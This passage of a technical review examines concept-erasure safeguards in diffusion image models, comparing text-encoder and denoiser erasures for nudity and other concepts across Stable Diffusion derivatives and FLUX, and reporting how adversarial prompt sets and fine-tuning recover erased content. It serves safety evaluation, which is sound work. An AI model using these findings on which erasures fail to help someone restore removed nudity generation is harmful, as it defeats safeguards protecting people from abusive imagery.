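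This was probably also a mild test. The LoRA changed only the U-Net, so the model still had the standard text encoder, and the swap caused no mismatch with a retrained one. The LoRA was meant to make images more attractive in general, not to teach the model about dogs, frogs or nudity. Many user-made LoRAs have a specific subject, and one trained on nude images would be a much harder test.

### A U-Net edited to remove something else

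Lee and colleagues report numbers for a changed denoiser in another experiment, although they present it as a way to combine two erasures. They paired a Stable Diffusion U-Net from which another method, SPEED, had removed 50 celebrities with a text encoder from which HiRM-S had removed nudity.

| Measure | HiRM-S encoder with the standard U-Net | HiRM-S encoder with the SPEED U-Net |
|---|---|---|
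| Ring-A-Bell, short prompts | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Ring-A-Bell, medium prompts | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Ring-A-Bell, long prompts | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| MMA | 3.30% | 1.70% |
| I2P | 0.66% | 0.43% |
| CLIP score on COCO | 0.306 | 0.304 |

Nudity removal carried over with no clear loss. The increase on the long Ring-A-Bell prompts is two images, since the percentages fit 95 prompts per list. However, SPEED limits how it changes the U-Net to preserve other concepts, so this denoiser was much closer to the original than DreamShaper's is likely to be. All these attacks also used fixed lists of prompts.

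Adding the erased encoder to SPEED made the model noticeably worse at drawing particular people, even though the encoder had been edited only to remove nudity. With SPEED alone, a classifier recognised 88.48% of the celebrities that the model was supposed to keep. After the encoder swap, it recognised 79.30%. The CLIP score barely reflected this loss. Many derivatives exist to produce particular characters or faces, so their users might notice a loss like this.

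### How much of the evidence covers user-made models

The attack rates measured on user-made derivatives come from DreamShaper and Protogen, both descended from Stable Diffusion 1.x. The AdvUnlearn results are from 2024 and the S-GRACE result is from 2025. None of these experiments included a user-made derivative of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, so the published evidence on encoder swaps for derivatives of these newer models is small, old and indirect.

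The nearest substitute is FLUX.1-dev itself, which differs from the model used for the erasure far more than DreamShaper does. Results on FLUX.1-dev can show whether an erased encoder has any effect in an unrelated model, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if someone erased a concept from FLUX's own encoders and loaded them into a fine-tuned FLUX.

### Replacing only CLIP in FLUX.1-dev

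Lee and colleagues replaced FLUX.1-dev's CLIP encoder with one erased by HiRM-R or Diff-QuickFix and left T5 unchanged. The table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged. The last two columns give HiRM-R's relative reduction in that share for FLUX.1-dev and for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same prompts.

| Prompts | Original CLIP | Diff-QuickFix | HiRM-R | HiRM-R's drop in FLUX.1-dev | HiRM-R's drop in Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
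|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, short | 88.42% | 57.89% | 37.89% | 57% | 100% |
| Ring-A-Bell, medium | 87.37% | 51.58% | 38.95% | 55% | 98% |
| Ring-A-Bell, long | 87.37% | 64.21% | 44.21% | 49% | 100% |
| MMA | 25.40% | 12.20% | 9.70% | 62% | 88% |
| I2P | 4.49% | 4.44% | 3.23% | 28% | 95% |

HiRM-R cut the detection rate on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 88.42% with the original encoder to 37.89%. It had blocked these prompts almost completely in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With only 95 prompts per list, the true rate with HiRM-R could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 48%, which is still well below the original encoder's rate. Some of the effect therefore carried over to an unrelated denoiser, which the theory gave no reason to expect.

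Lee and colleagues found a much larger difference between Diff-QuickFix and HiRM-R in FLUX.1-dev than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model. On the short Ring-A-Bell prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Diff-QuickFix left 6.32% of images flagged and HiRM-R left none. In FLUX.1-dev the difference grew to 20 percentage points. A good score on fixed prompts in the base model is therefore weak evidence that an encoder will work in other models.

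Lee and colleagues conclude that strong transfer is a distinct advantage of HiRM, not something that all erased CLIP encoders share. Their results support the claim that not all erased encoders transfer equally well, because Diff-QuickFix did worse than HiRM on every set of prompts. But calling strong transfer a distinct advantage of HiRM is too strong for a comparison of two methods in one model. They did not run the same test on AdvUnlearn, DES or TEA, and they tried only HiRM-R in FLUX.1-dev, even though HiRM-S had done better in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

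I2P is the only set of ordinary prompts on which the rate has been measured after swapping an erased encoder into FLUX.1-dev. The percentages correspond to 211 flagged images out of 4,703 with the original CLIP, 209 with Diff-QuickFix and 152 with HiRM-R. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce HiRM-R's reduction of 59 images (95% interval about 0.5 to 2 percentage points). That is a 28% drop in flagged images, but if many of the 211 were false positives, HiRM-R removed a larger share of the real nudity. Across all the ordinary prompts, the reduction is little more than one image per hundred prompts.

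Quality also fell less in FLUX.1-dev. The CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions stayed at 0.308 with HiRM-R and fell to 0.306 with Diff-QuickFix, whereas HiRM-R lowered it from 0.315 to 0.304 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This may be because FLUX.1-dev gets most of its information about the prompt from T5, so changes to CLIP affect its images less, whether the prompt is harmless or banned. In DreamShaper, by contrast, most of the quality loss carried over but most of the reduction in banned content did not.

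### The same swap in versions of FLUX with an altered denoiser

Lee and colleagues also loaded the HiRM-R encoder into three versions of FLUX.1-dev whose denoisers they had already trained to avoid nudity. They had used ESD, CA (which redirects a concept to a more general one) and EraseAnything (which other researchers designed for FLUX). These are the only fine-tuned versions of FLUX in any of the swap experiments. The results below are for the short Ring-A-Bell prompts.

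| Denoiser | Original CLIP | HiRM-R's CLIP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.42% | 37.89% | 57% |
| Trained with ESD | 41.05% | 12.63% | 69% |
| Trained with CA | 11.58% | 3.16% | 73% |
| Trained with EraseAnything | 29.47% | 3.16% | 89% |

The swap removed a larger share of the nudity when the denoiser already produced less of it. This fits the idea that the swap's effect depends on how readily the derivative produces nudity, so a FLUX model tuned towards nudity would probably show a smaller drop. The percentages for CA come from only 11 images before the swap and 3 after.

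The benefit varied across attacks. On MMA prompts, the rate for the CA version rose from 3.20% to 4.40% after the swap, though with 1,000 prompts that increase could be due to chance. On I2P, the rate fell for all three versions, by 0.42 to 1.07 percentage points.

### Replacing T5 as well

Farashah and colleagues replaced both text encoders in FLUX.1-dev with erased ones. The average attack success rate across MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D fell from 66.24% to 24.51% with encoders erased by TEA (a 63% relative drop) and to 31.78% with encoders erased by DES (a 52% relative drop). These rates are based on NudeNet's detections; LlavaGuard flagged far fewer of the images generated with TEA's encoders.

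In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the corresponding drops were 82% and 42%. TEA was less effective in FLUX.1-dev than in Stable Diffusion 3.5, while DES was slightly more effective. The difference between the two methods' final rates was 17 points in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 7 in FLUX.1-dev. An encoder's result in one of these models therefore only roughly predicted its result in the other.

The average also depends heavily on a small set of prompts. It gives the three lists equal weight, although Ring-A-Bell, by far the hardest for TEA, is the smallest, and MMA is several times larger than the other two together. Counting every prompt equally would give an attack success rate of about 15% after the swap, which is ten points lower, and a relative drop of 78%. Neither average is right in general, since nobody knows which attacks people would use.

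TEA, which replaces both encoders, achieved a larger relative drop than HiRM-R, which replaces only CLIP, on MMA prompts (82% compared with 62%), but a smaller one on Ring-A-Bell (33% compared with 49% to 57%). The two papers used different versions of the prompt list and different NudeNet thresholds, and false positives probably hid part of TEA's effect. With HiRM-R, the full concept can still reach the denoiser through T5, but these results don't establish how much of the remaining nudity came that way. Measuring this would require testing one method on the same prompts with only CLIP replaced, only T5 replaced, and both replaced.

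*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) also removes concepts from T5's output, but without changing T5's weights. It adds a small network called a sparse autoencoder to one layer of the encoder. While the model runs, this network estimates the part of the signal that represents the concept and subtracts it. In Wan2.2-5B, a text-to-video model, this cut the share of frames showing a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8%. The best layer varied by concept, which suggests that a method that always edits the same layer may work better for some concepts than others. However, the experiment tested an added component rather than an erased encoder transferred from elsewhere, and the effect lasts only while whoever runs the model keeps that component in place.

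## Does the erasure survive when someone fine-tunes an erased model?

If a developer erases a concept before releasing a model, every later derivative starts with that concept erased, but the developer can't control how users train it. Even harmless training has often undone erasures in the denoiser. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used ESD to remove 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on pictures of ten other celebrities. A classifier recognised the removed celebrities in 14% of images before this training and in 95% afterwards.

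The evidence on text encoders is much weaker. The closest test included AdvUnlearn, but the paper reporting that test doesn't specify whether the version tested edits the text encoder or the U-Net.

### What fine-tuning does to the erased encoder

| What the user does | Text encoder in the new derivative |
|---|---|
| Trains only the denoiser | The erased encoder, unchanged |
| Trains the denoiser and the encoder | The erased encoder plus whatever the training changed |
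| Trains a LoRA on the encoder | The erased encoder plus a small, removable addition |
| Merges with a model whose encoder is intact | A weighted average of the two encoders |

The maker of *sd1.4 text* trained only the denoiser, and the *Illustrious* paper calls this the usual practice. These two sources don't establish how many derivatives have a changed encoder. Comparing each derivative's encoder weights with those of its base would give a count and, for an erased base, show which derivatives still have the erased encoder.

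Freezing the text encoder preserves the erasure only if the training program loads the erased copy supplied with the base model. If it loads the public CLIP encoder instead, the derivative has no erasure from the start. Developers can do little about such choices because, as *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out, they cannot easily hold users who have the weights to a particular algorithm, dataset or protocol.

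**Training the encoder** can change the erasure itself. Some erasures are small edits. The settings that Farashah and colleagues give for TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 imply only about 16 encoder updates (two passes through 250 pairs in batches of 32). Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 steps. Training of that length could change an encoder far more than the erasure did, though not necessarily in a way that reverses it. There is some reason to expect a partial reversal, because ordinary training favours an encoder that can tell apart captions whose images look different, and TEA makes some of those captions harder to tell apart.

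**A LoRA** leaves the erased weights in place. Let $W$ be one of the original encoder's weight matrices and $E$ the change that erased the concept. With the LoRA loaded, the matrix is

$$W+E+BA .$$

The LoRA cancels the erasure completely only if $BA=-E$, which is impossible if $E$ has a higher rank than $BA$. Partial cancellation might still bring back some of the concept. Unloading the LoRA restores the erased encoder.

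**Merging** weakens the edit by a known amount. If the other model has the original encoder, the merged matrix is

$$\lambda(W+E)+(1-\lambda)W=W+\lambda E .$$

Merging an erased model equally with an intact one halves the edit, and a second such merge leaves a quarter of it. Because the encoder is nonlinear, half the edit may not produce half the erasure. Merging two derivatives that both kept the erased encoder frozen preserves the full edit.

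### Why a frozen erased encoder can lose its effect

Erasing a concept from the encoder leaves the denoiser able to produce it. Fine-tuning can connect that ability to the altered vectors.

In cross-attention, a token with vector $z$ contributes the value $W_Vz$. Let $z_i$ be the token vectors from the training captions and $g_i$ the gradient of the training error with respect to each token's value. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W_V$ by $-\eta\sum_i g_iz_i^{\top}$. If the erasure left some vector $v$ in concept prompts, the denoiser's response to it changes by

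$$\Delta(W_Vv)=-\eta\sum_i (z_i^{\top}v)\,g_i .$$

Fine-tuning changes the model's response to $v$ only if the training captions contain vectors that overlap with $v$. Captions about people and clothes probably overlap with what remains of "nude" more than captions about cars do. Training on nude pictures shifts the response towards nudity, because the gradients push the output towards those pictures. There is no obvious reason why training on harmless pictures would do the same.

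If a user trains on nude pictures whose captions mention the nudity, the denoiser can learn to use any remaining difference between the vectors of concept prompts and harmless prompts. HiRM-R may be especially vulnerable, since it moves concept prompts to unusual vectors that a denoiser could learn as it would a new word.

Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even if the captions don't name it. If nude pictures come with captions about a woman on a beach, the denoiser can link nudity to those words, which erasure methods try to preserve. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly attributes relearning in general to harmless concepts that remain in an erased model, such as "skin", which are related to nudity and make it easier to learn again.

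### Harmless training after the denoiser was erased

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods, none of which edits the text encoder. For each task, they erased a concept and then fine-tuned the model on harmless images of a similar kind, such as other celebrities or objects. Most runs used a LoRA and 1,000 steps. For UCE, they trained all the parameters.

The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the erased concept before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three random seeds. For the last column, the Q16 classifier judged violence, hate, self-harm and harassment, but not nudity.

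| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Violence and similar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The other two methods, SDD and SalUn, had not erased the celebrities well (56% and 36%) and ended at 97% and 94%. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 training steps on 250 images brought some of the concept back.

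UCE's erasure survived fine-tuning almost intact. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the matrices that carry the text encoder's output into the denoiser, so it is probably the closest of these methods to an encoder edit. When Suriyakumar and colleagues applied LoRA training after UCE, the erased celebrities did not return. This suggests that a direct edit to how the model processes text can withstand harmless training. The result for violent and similar content is less impressive, because UCE had left 64.9% of it in place and there was little for fine-tuning to restore.

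These tests may be harder on the erasure than a typical user's fine-tuning would be, because the training images came from the same broad category as the erased concept. For celebrities, the researchers also generated the training images. If they used the original Stable Diffusion to do so, training on those images would tend to move the model back towards its behaviour before the erasure.

Fine-tuning also made some models produce erased objects when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to a prompt for an aeroplane. This happened on at most 0.8% of about 2,000 prompts. An erased encoder would protect poorly against this, since the prompt doesn't mention the erased object.

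### Why the denoiser may be more exposed than the encoder

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified diffusion model to explain why erased concepts return. A single matrix $W$ estimates the noise $\varepsilon$ in a noisy image,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image. They represent the erased concept as a set of directions $C$ in which $W$ no longer produces any output, so $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ is the projection onto those directions. They conclude that some of the concept must return whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with $C$, even slightly.

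Their assumptions also allow an exact calculation. The gradient of the squared error is $2(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I)$, where $\Sigma_t=\mathbb{E}[x_tx_t^{\top}]$. Its part in the erased directions is therefore

$$P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C .$$

The noise has a component in every direction, and the erased model cannot estimate the part in $C$, so training on any images starts to repair the gap. In this model, training restores the ability to remove noise in $C$, which is much less than the ability to draw a particular celebrity.

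A model with an erased encoder has no such gap, because its denoiser is still the original one. If the erasure preserved the output for harmless prompts well, training on harmless pictures starts with little error to correct. This is a reason to expect an erasure in a frozen encoder to survive such training better than one in the denoiser. The argument is only suggestive, because the simplified model has no prompts or text encoder.

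### AdvUnlearn after harmless training

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 erasure methods, including AdvUnlearn, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned each erased model on about 5,000 ordinary COCO images with captions, then used NudeNet and LlavaGuard together to measure how often harmful prompts produced harmful images. They tried training all the U-Net's weights, training only its cross-attention layers, and training a LoRA.

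Their robustness score is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the harmfulness score. A value of 0.5 means no change, lower values mean more harmful images after training, and higher values mean fewer.

| Method | All U-Net weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
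| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |

AdvUnlearn did worst of all 11 methods with a LoRA and second worst with the other two kinds of training. Larger LoRAs did more damage, with scores of 0.194 at rank 4, 0.087 at rank 8 and 0.061 at rank 16. The score also varied with the type of harmless data used for training. When Alam and colleagues trained all the U-Net's weights, AdvUnlearn scored 0.294 with artistic images and 0.289 with medical ones, but 0.054 with Arabic captions and 0.045 with Hindi ones.

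The scores make small changes look large. If harmfulness is a percentage, as the paper's definition of safety implies, AdvUnlearn's 0.159 means a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, from 10.6% to about 12.3%. But the published numbers don't all fit this formula. SalUn produced harmful images only 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning, yet its LoRA score of 1.000 would require that rate to fall by more than seven percentage points. The results are therefore more reliable for showing that AdvUnlearn did worse than other methods than for measuring how much harmful content came back.

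Detector errors are another reason to be cautious about changes this small. Alam and colleagues asked three people to label 250 images and found that the detectors had wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. If fine-tuning changed the images' style enough to shift either rate slightly, that alone could produce a difference of a point or two.

The implications for text encoders depend on which version of AdvUnlearn Alam and colleagues used. Two of the three kinds of training changed only the U-Net. If the model had AdvUnlearn's erased encoder throughout, its low scores are direct evidence that harmless training of the U-Net can weaken an erasure in a frozen encoder. If it had the version that erases in the U-Net, the scores provide no evidence about encoders. Zhang and colleagues recommend the encoder version, which makes it the more likely choice, but Alam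 and colleagues describe the text encoder of these models as a frozen CLIP and don't mention replacing it.

The LoRA result is even harder to interpret because the paper's main text describes LoRAs on both the U-Net and the text encoder, while the appendix discusses only the U-Net. A LoRA on the text encoder could have altered the erasure directly.

The AdvUnlearn model may also have been damaged before fine-tuning. Its FID fell by 57 points during fine-tuning, so it must have started above 57, whereas Zhang and colleagues report about 19 to 20 for both versions. The higher FID could come from a smaller sample of images or from a model that was already producing poor ones. If the model was damaged, harmless training that restored its ability to draw people could also have restored some nudity.

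ESD's scores are above 0.5 in all three columns, so by this measure it became slightly safer after training. Suriyakumar and colleagues found the opposite, but they used different concepts, training images and detectors, any of which might explain the disagreement. So a developer can't assume that an erasure will survive one harmless dataset because it survived another.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* that models treated with leading erasure methods can become nearly as harmful as they were originally, even when the fine-tuning data is entirely harmless. They explain this by saying that the methods make a model safe only at its current weights, while nearby weights, which a short training run can reach, may still be unsafe.

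### Training on the erased concept itself

Fine-tuning on data that contains the concept is a harder test, because it directly rewards producing the concept. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful images largely restored an erased model's ability to produce them. They discuss erased models in general, so that figure may not apply to a model with a frozen erased encoder. But such a model is clearly vulnerable, because its denoiser can already produce the concept and only has to learn which vectors should trigger it.

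Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning from TEA's threat model. They consider attackers who use the model's weights and gradients to find better prompts, but not attackers who change the weights. TEA's low attack success rates, including those for attackers with full access to the model, therefore provide no evidence about whether the erasure survives fine-tuning.

Even if the encoder were perfectly erased and stayed frozen during fine-tuning, the denoiser could still learn to produce nudity regardless of the prompt. At most, the encoder could stop it from learning to produce nudity only when asked, and a user might accept a model that also produces it for harmless prompts.

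### Defences against relearning

Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed an early defence in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. According to Li and colleagues, the method separates harmful from harmless data in the model's internal representation, which makes harmful abilities harder to recover. Li and colleagues compared it with a competing method of their own and found that it noticeably reduced the quality of ordinary images and was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than existing methods.

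*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* describes a more drastic defence, tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. It adds a training objective to an existing erasure method, which determines whether the erasure is in the encoder or the denoiser. The model behaves like any other erased model until someone trains it on the erased concept. That training then damages related concepts such as "skin", which makes the erased concept harder to relearn. But someone with a legitimate reason to train on the erased concept, such as a medical illustrator, could trigger the same damage.

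Li and colleagues' defence, ResAlign, works on the denoiser. During the erasure, it simulates the fine-tuning that a user might do later and penalises any harmful ability that this brings back:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\beta\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr].$$

$\theta$ denotes the denoiser's weights, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ denotes the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the negative of the ordinary training error on harmful images, so it rises as the model gets better at producing them. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ penalises differences from the original model on harmless prompts.

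The difficulty is to calculate how a change in $\theta$ affects $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, because following every step of the simulated training would take too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat fine-tuning as a search for nearby weights that fit the user's data:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$ is the user's training loss, and $\gamma$ controls how far the weights may move. With this approximation, the gradient they need is the solution $x$ of

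$$\Bigl(H+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}I\Bigr)x=\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$ at $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. They solve it by starting from $x=0$ and repeatedly replacing $x$ with $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-\gamma Hx$. This requires only the final fine-tuned weights and products of $H$ with a vector, which standard software can compute without storing $H$.

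ResAlign varies the datasets, training methods and settings in its simulations to prepare the model for different users. Li and colleagues report that ResAlign preserved safety after fine-tuning better than earlier methods, including when the training data contained some harmful images.

ResAlign would need changes before it could protect an erased encoder. Its approximation assumes that the developer and the user train the same weights, so that the user's result stays close to the developer's. If the erased encoder is frozen during fine-tuning, the user trains the denoiser instead of the encoder the developer changed. ResAlign's simulation of fine-tuning would therefore have to train the denoiser and then measure how the encoder should change in response.

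If fine-tuning weakens the erasure, whoever hosts the derivative can repeat it. When Alam and colleagues did this with three methods, RECE recovered 86% of its original safety level, ESD 81%, and FMN, another method that edits the denoiser, 60%. If a user's training changed an erased text encoder, the host could reload the developer's version. That would restore the encoder exactly but wouldn't undo what the denoiser had learned, so the erasure might work only in part, as with any encoder swap.

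## Does erasing the image-making network carry over better?

No published measurement shows that erasing a concept from the denoiser, the network that makes the image, carries over better than erasing it from the text encoder. Swapping an edited denoiser into a derivative would discard the fine-tuning that makes the derivative different. Small add-on modules avoid this problem, and researchers have attached them to several community models. But the researchers report example images rather than detection rates, so their results can't be compared with those of the encoder swaps in DreamShaper and Protogen.

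### Why an edited denoiser can't simply be loaded

Let $W$ be a weight matrix in the base model's denoiser. ESD or a similar method changes it to $W+E$ to erase a concept, while the maker of a derivative changes it to $W+F$ by fine-tuning. Loading $W+E$ into the derivative would overwrite $W+F$, so the fine-tuning change $F$ would be lost. Swapping the encoder loses no fine-tuning if the derivative's maker left the encoder frozen.

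The alternative is to add the erasure to the fine-tuning, which gives $W+F+E$. This happens automatically when a user loads a LoRA onto an erased base. For a fully fine-tuned derivative, someone would have to subtract the original base weights from the erased ones and add the difference to the derivative's weights. The sum might not erase the concept, because the erasure method computed $E$ to work with the base model's other layers, and fine-tuning has changed those too.

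### SPM: an erasure in a separate file

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, designed an erasure as an add-on from the start. Their module, SPM, leaves the denoiser's weights alone and adds a term to the output of its linear and convolutional layers. For a layer with input $x$ and a prompt $p$, the output becomes

$$y=Wx+\gamma(p)\,(v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}x)\,v_{\text{sig}} .$$

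The module uses $v_{\text{reg}}$ to measure how strongly the concept appears in the layer's input, then shifts the output in the direction $v_{\text{sig}}$. It is a rank-one LoRA with an extra factor $\gamma(p)$, and it adds only about 0.05% to the model's size.

Training adjusts only the two vectors in each layer. The erasing loss has the same target as ESD's, except that a developer can replace the empty prompt with a substitute for the concept. A second loss penalises changes to the output for other concepts. Training samples these concepts more often the less they resemble the erased one.

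During image generation, $\gamma(p)$ controls the strength of the erasure. It is the larger of two numbers: the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name in CLIP's text representation, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. For a long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is 0.46, but both words of the name appear, so the module works at full strength.

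### How well SPM transfers

Lyu and colleagues trained modules to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without further training, to version 1.5 and three popular community models: ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper 8. In the sample images, the module for "cat" worked even on cats with human features. The cats disappeared or turned into people, who often kept the cat ears. The module for "nudity" covered exposed bodies in ChilloutMix, which Lyu and colleagues describe as optimised towards such content.

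The paper gives no detection rates for any of the community models. Its main nudity result, an 85.3% reduction on I2P as measured by NudeNet, comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself. The paper also describes a failure on a community model, where the nudity module did not clothe the people in the images until its strength was doubled from 1 to 2. It is unclear whether the base model needed less, since the paper lists 2 as the setting for its nudity experiments in general.

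Lyu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the module's independence from the model. Training leaves the base weights fixed and stores the erasure entirely in the added vectors, which can be moved to another model. This explains why the module can be loaded into a derivative, but not why it should still work there. To work, $v_{\text{reg}}$ must still detect the concept in the derivative's activations, and $v_{\text{sig}}$ must still suppress it in later layers. Both are plausible for a derivative close to Stable Diffusion 1.4, since training fitted the vectors to that model's activations.

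The module also works only in models whose layers have the same shape as the original's. An SPM for Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not fit SDXL, so each model family needs its own SPM. An erased CLIP encoder, by contrast, can be loaded into FLUX.1-dev.

SPM also took less time than ESD when a concept had to be erased from two or more models. Training an SPM module took 1.2 hours per concept, however many models used it, while ESD took 0.7 hours per concept for each model. For 20 concepts and five models, Lyu and colleagues estimate 24.5 hours for SPM and 70.25 hours for ESD, including the time to generate 60 images per model. Newer methods have made this saving less important. According to Farashah and colleagues, UCE edits a denoiser in about two seconds, so a host could repeat the edit for each derivative.

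### SPM under attack

Kim and Qi describe SPM in their survey as precise and transferable. It is precise, but adversarial prompts easily get past it. Farashah and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same three lists of attacks they used for the encoder methods:

| Method | What it changes | Average attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | nothing | 92.58% | not given | 31.45 |
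| SPM | add-on to the denoiser | 82.84% | 5.52 | 31.36 |
| UCE | denoiser weights | 43.36% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| ESD | denoiser weights | 32.62% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | denoiser weights | 4.03% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| GLoCE | add-on to the denoiser | 3.10% | 13.98 | 30.16 |
| TEA | text encoder | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

SPM hardly affected ordinary images, but it reduced successful attacks by only 11%. Even if the full effect carried over to a derivative, SPM would offer little protection against someone trying to bypass it.

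The factor $\gamma(p)$ may be part of the reason. If a prompt doesn't contain the word "nudity", the module's strength depends on the prompt's CLIP similarity to that word, and adversarial prompts can describe a nude scene without closely resembling the word. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues on "Mickey" shows how much $\gamma(p)$ can weaken an erasure. Using it reduced the share of images that a classifier assigned to the substitute rather than to Mickey from 35.12% to 13.50%. They argue that Mickey was gone from the pictures in both cases and that the difference came from other parts of the image, such as the background.

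GLoCE's result shows that an add-on to the denoiser can resist these attacks. GLoCE adds a low-rank module for each concept, and the module acts only where features of the developing image activate it, so a misleading prompt alone may not switch it off. But GLoCE did worse when the attacker could use the model's weights. In the ten-celebrity test by Farashah and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time against GLoCE, compared with 4% against TEA, 76% against UCE and 92% against ESD.

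These results support Farashah and colleagues' view that erasure is more robust in the text encoder, at least against attackers with access to the weights. With fixed lists of prompts, the method matters more than which network it edits. GLoCE and SalUn did far better than Safe-CLIP, even though Safe-CLIP edits the text encoder.

### Later denoiser methods on community models

Two later papers also show concepts being erased in the denoisers of derivatives. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) introduces AdaVD. While the model runs, AdaVD takes each value in the denoiser's cross-attention layers and removes the part that points in the concept's direction. It can calculate that direction with the derivative's own $W_V$, so it doesn't depend on vectors fitted to another model. The paper shows Tom Cruise removed from Realistic Vision, SpongeBob from DreamShaper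 and Pikachu from ChilloutMix, while Bruce Lee, Pooh Bear and Little Pony remain.

*SPEED* (2025) applies its method to DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, erasing Snoopy and Van Gogh's style together. Like the SPM examples, the pictures show concepts with well-known names. They don't show how often the erasure fails, or whether it would work for nudity.

Lee and colleagues compared erasure in the U-Net with erasure in the text encoder for one derivative, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a LoRA for more attractive images. They loaded the LoRA onto U-Nets from which UCE or MACE had erased "dog", which gives the sum $W+E+BA$, and separately combined the LoRA with erased encoders. The dog disappeared with either U-Net, so a U-Net edit can survive the addition of a LoRA. However, UCE changed the pose of a cat that should have stayed the same, and MACE removed the cat and added unrelated objects. The cat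 remained with HiRM-R's encoder.

This is weak evidence that erasing the encoder carries over better, because it consists of a few images chosen by HiRM's developers. UCE and MACE may have damaged the cat even without the LoRA, in which case the problem would be the erasure itself rather than its transfer.

### Denoiser edits made for FLUX

Lee and colleagues compared an encoder erased elsewhere with denoiser edits made for FLUX.1-dev itself, and found that the best of these edits did better than the transferred encoder. On the short Ring-A-Bell prompts, HiRM-R's encoder left more nudity than CA or EraseAnything, slightly less than ESD, and much less than UCE. NudeNet still flagged 65.26% of images with UCE. HiRM-R did worse than ESD on the long prompts and had the highest nudity rate of the five methods on MMA.

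The unmodified T5 put the edited encoder at a disadvantage, but editing the encoder changed the pictures less. It left the CLIP score at 0.308, while CA lowered it to 0.302. Lee and colleagues observed that ESD, CA and EraseAnything often altered the composition and background.

### Using both

An erased text encoder can be combined with an erased denoiser because the two erasures change different weights. Adding HiRM-R's encoder to the erased FLUX denoisers reduced nudity further. Lee and colleagues call this effect synergistic, meaning that the two erasures together achieve more than their separate results would suggest.

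One way to check is to assume that the encoder removes the same share of nudity with any denoiser. On the short prompts, the encoder alone cut the share of images flagged for nudity from 88.42% to 37.89%, which is 43% of the original rate. ESD's denoiser alone left 41.05% flagged, so adding the encoder should reduce that to 43% of 41.05%, or 17.6%. The table compares such predictions with the measured rates.

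| Prompts | Denoiser method | Denoiser alone | Predicted for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, short | ESD | 41.05% | 17.6% | 12.63% |
| Ring-A-Bell, short | CA | 11.58% | 5.0% | 3.16% |
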